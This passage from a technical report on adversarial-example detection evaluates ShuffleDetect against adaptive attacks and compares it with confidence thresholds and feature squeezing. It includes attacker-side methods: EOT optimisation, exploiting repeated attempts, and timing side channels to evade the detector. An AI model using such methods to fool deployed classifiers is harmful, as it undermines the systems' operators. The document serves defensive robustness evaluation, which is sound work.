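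The computation would be feasible. Classifying the image and its copies takes about eight seconds in their tests, and computing a gradient typically takes about three times as long as a classification. At that rate, 100 steps would take around 40 minutes per image on one processor, and much less if the attacker processed the copies together.

Drawing new permutations takes the defender only 0.064 seconds per image, so there is little reason to reuse them. But an adversarial example that keeps its label under 60% of all permutations will nearly always pass, whichever 100 the defender draws. Keeping the permutations secret helps only against perturbations that rely on particular permutations.

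Fresh permutations also make the verdict vary between attempts, which helps an attacker who can try again. An example that passes 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. The defender could block users who trigger repeated alarms, or derive the permutations from the image and a secret number. With the second approach, resubmitting an identical image gives an identical result, but the attacker could still make a tiny change to the image to get new permutations.

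Stopping early may also leak information, because a clear case takes about 50 copies and a close one nearly 100. An attacker who can measure the response time could tell whether a change to the image brought it closer to passing. Processing all the copies at once would remove this signal.

### Adaptive attacks on other defences

Like temporal shuffling, many other defences have failed against attacks designed to beat them. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, using loss functions designed for the purpose. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that several defences had only made gradients hard to compute or very noisy. They used EOT against the random defences, including one that randomly resizes and pads images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020)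 broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

An attacker who must fool a classifier and evade a detector has two goals that can conflict, because a step that makes the wrong label more likely may also make the input easier to detect. Bryniarski and colleagues (2021) evaded four published detectors with a version of PGD whose steps improve one goal without undoing progress on the other. The conflict should be milder for a shuffling detector, because the attacker wants the same wrong label before and after the shuffle, so many changes will serve both goals.

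Gao and colleagues (2022) studied random preprocessing in general, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, and found a trade-off that bears directly on premise 1: the better a network tolerates the random transformation, the less the transformation protects it. The extreme case is the transformer without a position encoding described earlier, on which a shuffle along the model's own grid has no effect. Training a network on shuffled images to reduce false alarms would move it toward this extreme.

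Shuffling can still work as a defence when the network tolerates shuffling of clean inputs but not of perturbed ones, as I3D does under ordinary I-FGSM. The trade-off applies when the attacker looks for perturbations that, like clean content, survive shuffling. On I3D, such perturbations exist for more than 99% of the test videos.

Adversarial training does not easily fix a random defence. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained their random defence against a 50-step version of their attack, its accuracy under the full attack rose only from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below the 45.3% and 46.9% of two adversarially trained networks without random transformations. They suspect that 50 steps were too few to produce strong training examples, and 1,000 steps would have required too much computation.

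### What robust detection would imply

Tramèr (2022) showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection has only a limited advantage over recovery. If a classifier with a detector withstands every perturbation up to ε on some share of inputs, one can use it to build a classifier that has no option to reject and withstands every perturbation up to ε/2 on at least the same share.

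Given a possibly altered input z, the construction searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and outputs its label. Suppose z was made by altering a clean input x by at most ε/2, and the original system handles x robustly. The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x. The original system never accepts a wrong label that close to x, so the output is correct.

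Nobody could run this classifier in practice because it searches an enormous number of possible images, but the result is still useful for checking large claims. A detector that failed on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 16/255, counting both false alarms and missed attacks, would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The two adversarially trained networks in the comparison above reach less than 47% at 8/255. Later networks have done better, but if a simple detector achieved such a result, it is more likely that the attack was weak than that the detector had solved the problem.

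The same calculation gives a less striking result for ShuffleDetect because it raises many false alarms. At the 51% threshold, it flags 32.7% of clean photographs and misses 5.5% of the untargeted evolutionary examples, which had a budget of 8/255. If no attack with that budget did better, the system would fail on at most 38.2% of the photographs. That would imply that a classifier with at least 61.8% robust accuracy at 4/255 on the same photographs could be built from ordinary networks without adversarial training. This is not impossible, but it is a much stronger claim than Chitic and colleagues make, and an evolutionary search that ignores the detector cannot support it.

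### What a convincing test would include

The failures above suggest several requirements for testing a shuffling defence:

1. **A perturbation that shuffling cannot change.** For video, this is the same perturbation in every frame. For images, it is one tile the size of a patch, repeated across the grid. Both are simple to optimise, and an EOT attack that does worse than either has not converged.
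2. **An objective that matches the defence.** Against an ensemble that averages scores, the attack should compute its loss from the averaged scores. Against a detector, it should seek one wrong label that survives in enough copies to stay below the threshold.
3. **Enough samples and steps.** The researchers should increase both until accuracy or detection stops falling, and report the numbers they used.
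4. **Basic checks on the attack.** Knowing the defence should never make the attack weaker. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows and reach zero when the budget is unlimited, since the attacker could then replace the input with one from another class.
5. **Fresh orders for scoring.** The orders used to score an adversarial example should differ from those used to create it, unless the real defence reuses its orders. Sitawarin and colleagues scored each example ten times with different random draws and reported the average with a confidence interval. A system that allows repeated attempts also needs a test of how often an example succeeds at least once.
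6. **The right measure of success for a detector.** This is the share of inputs for which the attacker obtains a wrong label without being flagged, together with the false positive rate at the same threshold.
7. **An attack that uses only queries.** It can reveal weaknesses that a failed gradient attack misses, although random answers make queries less informative.

The computation required is large but manageable. An attack with 1,000 steps and ten sampled orders per step needs 10,000 gradient computations per video, compared with 30 for the ordinary I-FGSM attack. A random sample of 100 videos would need a million, about 18 times as many as the ordinary attack used on all 1,900 videos. With 100 videos, the margin of error would be at most about ten percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 97.6% in the first EOT test on I3D from the 0.6% in the revised one.

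## Comparison with confidence-based detectors

A classifier outputs a confidence with every label, so a detector that checks only that number needs very little extra computation. If it caught the same attacks as shuffling, there would be little reason to classify 100 shuffled copies of every image. No published study appears to have compared a shuffling detector with a plain confidence threshold. The closest evidence comes from a comparison of shuffling with feature squeezing and from separate measurements of networks' confidence when an attack succeeds.

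### Scores from a single prediction

A pure confidence detector runs the network once and computes a score from its output. Three scores are common:

- The maximum softmax probability is the confidence itself. The detector flags an input if this probability falls below a threshold.
- The margin is the top label's probability minus the second label's. A small margin means that the network nearly chose another label.
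- The energy score uses the logits. *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection* (2025) gives the formula −T log Σ exp(zⱼ/T), where the zⱼ are the logits and T is a constant, which the paper sets to 1. Large logits make the energy strongly negative, so a detector flags inputs with high energy.

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give a confidence of 0.867, a margin of 0.750 and an energy of −5.14. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −15.14. Energy therefore also depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes.

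In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for detecting ordinary mistakes and inputs unlike the training data. On CIFAR-10, their network had an average confidence of 80% even on images it misclassified. Its confidence was usually higher on images it classified correctly, so the score separated the two groups with an AUC of 93%. A digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but the score still separated noise from digits with an AUC of 90%.

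Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to a separate paper, and their results may not apply to such examples. A network often assigns low confidence to its ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can keep optimising until the network assigns very high confidence to the wrong label.

### How feature squeezing works

Feature squeezing transforms the input, as shuffling does, but then reads the full set of probabilities. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) accordingly groups it with methods that compare a model's behaviour under transformations, and puts softmax and energy scores in a separate group. On ImageNet, the detector works as follows:

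1. Classify the image and store the probabilities of all the labels.
2. Make three simplified copies. One stores each colour value in 5 bits instead of 8. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 window. The third uses non-local means, which averages each pixel with others whose 3-by-3 surroundings look similar, within an 11-by-11 search window.
3. Classify each copy and add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the stored ones.
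4. Flag the image if the largest of the three sums exceeds 1.2128.

Each sum is twice the total probability that moves between labels, so a threshold of 1.2128 means that at least 60.6% of the probability must move before the detector flags the image.

These transformations affect the classification of clean images much less than shuffling does. *Feature Squeezing* reports that a MobileNet network classified 69.7% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly before squeezing and between 65.4% and 69.4% afterwards, depending on the transformation. Chitic and colleagues found that a shuffle with 16 patches changed the predicted label of about a third of the photographs that their networks had originally classified correctly.

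### Where the methods disagree

The next table shows three invented images, for which squeezing and a typical shuffle are assumed to have the same effect. The confidence detector flags any image classified with less than 50% confidence.

| Image | Before | After | Confidence detector | Feature squeezing | Label comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bear 98%, dog 1%, others 1% | Bear 30%, dog 20%, others 50% | Not flagged | Score 1.36, flagged | Same label |
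| B | Bear 45%, dog 40%, others 15% | Bear 40%, dog 45%, others 15% | Flagged | Score 0.10, not flagged | Label changes |
| C | Bear 99%, others 1% | Bear 95%, others 5% | Not flagged | Score 0.08, not flagged | Same label |

Altering image A leaves its top label unchanged but sharply lowers that label's probability. Only feature squeezing detects this change, because the confidence detector doesn't use the altered copy and ShuffleDetect compares only the top labels. Image B is close to the boundary between two labels, so a tiny change reverses their order. ShuffleDetect would count this as a full disagreement, although only 5% of the probability has moved. If image C is adversarial, all three methods fail to detect it.

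Chitic and colleagues expect cases like image A. They note that even when a shuffle leaves the label unchanged, the probabilities probably change substantially. ShuffleDetect could use those probabilities too, but this might not help, because shuffling also breaks up clean photographs. A score that responds to every loss of confidence could therefore raise even more false alarms.

### The direct comparison

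Chitic and colleagues ran both detectors on the same adversarial photographs, using ShuffleDetect's 51% threshold and the squeezing settings given above. The table shows detection rates in percent, averaged over their networks, and also includes ShuffleDetect's results at the 91% threshold. A few of the 51% figures are 0.1 points higher than those given earlier because Chitic and colleagues rounded them differently in their comparison.

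| Attack | ShuffleDetect, 51% | ShuffleDetect, 91% | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted evolutionary search | 100 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Targeted BIM | 100 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Targeted PGD, L∞ | 100 | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| Targeted PGD, L2 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Untargeted evolutionary search | 94.5 | 78.9 | 40.6 |
| Untargeted FGSM | 87.3 | 60.7 | 83.4 |
| Untargeted BIM | 83.8 | 59.3 | 94.7 |
| Untargeted PGD, L∞ | 83.8 | 59.2 | 94.7 |
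| Untargeted PGD, L2 | 79.1 | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| Untargeted Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 90.4 | 69.7 | 92.8 |
| DeepFool | 95.9 | 82.1 | 97.4 |
| Average | 92.2 | 78.1 | 89.7 |

At the 51% threshold, ShuffleDetect has the higher average, but the comparison depends on which attacks are included. Without untargeted evolutionary search, ShuffleDetect would average 92.0% and feature squeezing 94.5%. BIM and the L∞ version of PGD gave almost identical results, and counting them as one attack would widen ShuffleDetect's lead to 92.3% against 88.2%.

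### Unequal false positive rates

A fair comparison of detection rates requires equal false positive rates. ShuffleDetect flagged 32.7% of the clean photographs at the 51% threshold. Chitic and colleagues did not measure the corresponding rate for feature squeezing, explaining that its published rate depends on a comparison with another detector, MagNet.

That explanation does not fit the threshold they used. *Feature Squeezing* matches MagNet's false positive rates in one test, but only on MNIST (0.40%) and CIFAR-10 (1.28%). It sets the ImageNet threshold of 1.2128 separately, so that at most 5% of a set of clean photographs would exceed it. On a second set of clean photographs, the false positive rate was 8.33%. If that rate also holds for the networks in the comparison, ShuffleDetect raised about four times as many false alarms.

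ShuffleDetect's 91% threshold brings the false positive rates closer together, with ShuffleDetect's at 15.0%, but lowers its average detection rate to 78.1%. Feature squeezing does better against every untargeted attack except evolutionary search, while ShuffleDetect remains slightly better against most targeted attacks.

The figure of 8.33% is uncertain in this setting. With the same squeezers, threshold and perturbation budgets, *Feature Squeezing* detected 43.4% of FGSM examples and 64.4% of BIM examples on its MobileNet, while Chitic and colleagues report 88.0% and 94.7% on theirs. Different photographs, network weights or software might explain the gap. But if their version of feature squeezing reacts more strongly to images in general, it probably also flags more clean photographs. They could have checked this by running it on their 100 clean photographs, which would have taken only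 4,000 passes across the ten networks.

One reviewer of the first version of the paper by Chitic and colleagues called the results doubtful, citing the 32.7% false positive rate, and asked the researchers to compare their claim of "low false positive rates" with the literature. Another called the lack of any comparison with other detectors "a major weakness". The published version added the test against feature squeezing, but that test compares only detection rates, and the abstract still describes the false positive rates as low.

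### When attacks are rare

If π is the share of adversarial inputs, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Chitic and colleagues report an average detection rate of 93.8% for ShuffleDetect, giving targeted and untargeted attacks equal weight. At that rate and a false positive rate of 32.7%, only 0.3% of its alarms would be correct if one input in 1,000 were adversarial. In a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, about 74% would be correct.

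A better detection rate would barely change the result. Even if ShuffleDetect caught every attack, 99.7% of its alarms would still be false. For half of its alarms to be correct at its present detection rate, it would have to flag fewer than one clean input in 1,000.

Feature squeezing does not meet that standard either. With a detection rate of 89.7% and a false positive rate of 8.33%, about 1.1% of its alarms would be correct. *Feature Squeezing* acknowledges that a high false positive rate makes a detector useless for many security tasks because most real inputs are harmless. It also reports that a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10 cut the false positive rate from 4.93% to 1.28% but lowered detection of successful attacks from 84.5% to 61.9%.

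A high AUC can hide this problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the detection rate. When they used confidence to find the 1.7% of images that a digit classifier got wrong, the AUC was 97% but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 48%.

### How confident adversarial examples are

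Xu and colleagues define two kinds of adversarial example, and the difference between them explains much of what a confidence detector catches and misses. The first kind uses the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it ends close to the boundary between two labels, where the network's confidence should be low. The second kind maximizes the loss within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so the attacker continues after the label changes, and the network's confidence in the wrong label can become very high.

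*Feature Squeezing* reports the average confidence, in percent, for several attacks. The researchers adjusted the attacks to produce confident examples because detectors could easily reject less confident ones. The Carlini-Wagner attacks in the table are targeted.

| Inputs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.2 | 75.5 |
| DeepFool | 73.5 | 79.6 |
| FGSM | 84.9 | 64.0 |
| BIM | 95.3 | 99.7 |
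| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 97.9 | 76.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 98.2 | 90.3 |

On ImageNet, a detector that flags inputs with confidence below 90% would flag clean photographs at least five times as often as BIM examples. The BIM examples have an average confidence of 99.7%, so at most 2.9% of them can fall below the threshold. Clean photographs average only 75.5%, so at least 16% of them must fall below it.

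DeepFool shows that a small perturbation does not guarantee low confidence. Classifier confidence on its adversarial examples was much lower than on clean images for CIFAR-10, as expected, but slightly higher for ImageNet. DeepFool's last step may have carried many of the ImageNet examples well past the decision boundary.

Recent tests confirm that models can be more confident on adversarial inputs than on clean ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares confidence with a score for how consistently a model labels perturbed copies of an input. Against PGD attacks that ignored the detector, the consistency score beat both the maximum softmax probability and the margin in all 42 runs at every budget. The maximum softmax probability did worse than guessing because the attack raised the model's confidence. These results support consistency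 checks in general but do not measure how well shuffling works on its own.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that both softmax and energy scores may miss adversarial inputs that receive confident wrong labels, so switching from softmax to energy does not solve this problem. According to *AEGIS* (2026), early confidence-based detectors relied on perturbations lowering the model's confidence, but an adaptive attack can keep it high.

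Some attacks, however, produce suspiciously large logits. This doesn't show in the confidence, which is so close to 1 that limited decimal precision can round it to exactly 1. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes this effect and sets its threshold on the logits instead, to catch attacks that have optimised too far. An attacker who knows about such a limit can stop earlier, while the logits still look normal.

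### Whether shuffling covers the gaps

The patch-size experiment by Chitic and colleagues provides indirect evidence that shuffling catches attacks a confidence threshold would miss. Its adversarial examples all had a confidence of at least 99.9%, so a detector that flags low confidence would miss them unless its threshold were high enough to also flag every clean image below that level. A single shuffle with 16 patches removed the target label from most of them, though this was easier because the attacks were targeted.

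*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) tested another detector that checks predictions under transformations, using Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The detector also did relatively well against confident attacks, and its advantage over competing methods became clearer when the attack's confidence parameter, κ, rose from 0 to 8.

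A low-confidence threshold would probably catch few of the adversarial examples that ShuffleDetect misses. It should work best against attacks that stop near a decision boundary, such as DeepFool, but ShuffleDetect already catches 95.9% of DeepFool examples. ShuffleDetect misses 16.2% of untargeted BIM examples, which classifiers tend to label with very high confidence.

Much stronger attacks could defeat both methods, because they also raise the wrong label's confidence. Sharma and Chen used such attacks to bypass feature squeezing. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports an AUC of 0.73 for the consistency score at a budget of 8/255, compared with 0.88 for a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of normal inputs.

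Feature squeezing can miss an attack that stops just after the label changes. Suppose the wrong label has a probability of 46% and the correct label 45%. Even if squeezing restores the correct label to 100%, only 55% of the probability moves. The resulting score of 1.10 is below the threshold of 1.2128, although a label comparison would detect the change.

This may be why feature squeezing detected only 40.6% of the untargeted evolutionary examples, since that attack changes pixels in small steps and can stop near the boundary. Chitic and colleagues do not explain the result. The high detection rate for DeepFool seems to be evidence against this explanation, but DeepFool's examples may lie further past the boundary than its design suggests.

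### Combining detectors

The simplest combination flags an input if either detector does. It catches at least as many attacks as the better detector, but its false positive rate is at least as high as that of the worse one. For example, adding a confidence threshold that flags 5% of clean photographs to ShuffleDetect at 51% would give a combined false positive rate between 32.7% and 37.7% and would catch few extra attacks.

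Flagging an input only when both detectors flag it would lower the false positive rate to 5% or less, but it would miss nearly all confident attacks, including those that shuffling catches by itself. Feature squeezing would work better with shuffling under this rule. If feature squeezing has a false positive rate of 8.33%, the combined rate can be no higher. The pair would catch at least 78.5% of the untargeted BIM examples, even if their misses never overlapped, but no more than 40.6% of the untargeted evolutionary examples.

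Confidence might be more useful for reducing shuffling's false alarms. A clean photograph whose top two labels have nearly equal scores can easily change label when shuffled, so a disagreement there is weaker evidence of an attack than one on an image the network was 99.9% sure about. A detector could require more disagreements when the original confidence is low. This would help only if most false alarms come from clean photographs with low confidence, and it would let more minimal attacks through. Researchers could test it with data they already produce, because the first pass gives the confidence for every photograph.

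Of existing detectors, the one in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* comes closest to combining shuffling with output scores. It compares an ordinary network with one trained on images whose pixels were shuffled with a key. It uses logits rather than confidences because each network's confidences must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which limits what the detector can learn from them. Liu and colleagues instead train a neural network on the scores from nine transformations, so it can learn which combinations of scores to trust. Both detectors need adversarial examples for training, whereas ShuffleDetect and feature squeezing do not.

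Feature squeezing itself combines scores, and its results show that adding a score can reduce detection of some attacks. The largest of three scores is at least as high as any one of them, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to limit false positives. On ImageNet, *Feature Squeezing* reports that combining squeezers raised detection of BIM from 55.6% with the best single squeezer to 64.4%, but lowered detection of one targeted Carlini-Wagner attack from 95.7% to 91.5%.

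Other recent detectors track confidence across altered copies or between parts of a model. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask across the image and measures how much the prediction changes. Masking lowers the model's confidence and changes its label more for adversarial examples than for clean images, so a threshold on this instability can detect adversarial examples. Instability could also be measured across shuffled copies, although shuffling would probably make predictions on clean images much less stable than a small mask does.

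*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) compares the confidence of two branches of one defended model and flags an input if the first branch's confidence exceeds the second's by more than 0.1. In a test with examples from only one attack, its average accuracy was 82.5% when the two stages of the test used the same dataset and 79.0% when they used different ones.

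All of these combinations still need to be tested against adaptive attacks. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, an attacker could make detection collapse by giving more weight to keeping predictions stable, but the attack then fooled the model less often. The study did not test stronger adaptive attacks and does not claim robustness.

### Cost

A confidence detector adds almost no computation, because the network has to classify the image anyway. Feature squeezing needs four passes through the network, plus the time to filter the image. ShuffleDetect needs up to 101 passes. At the speed Chitic and colleagues measured, one processor classifies 1,000 images in about 78 seconds. Feature squeezing would take about five minutes for the same images, excluding filtering, and ShuffleDetect would take about 2.2 hours if it ran all 101 passes for every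 image.

A defender could save most of that time by running feature squeezing first and shuffling only the images it flags. If feature squeezing flags 8.33% of clean images, a clean image needs about 12 passes on average. Because both detectors must flag an image for it to be treated as adversarial, this approach would still miss most untargeted evolutionary attacks.

Unlike both alternatives, ShuffleDetect needs only the top label, so people can use it with an online classifier that does not return probabilities. However, each check may take 101 queries.
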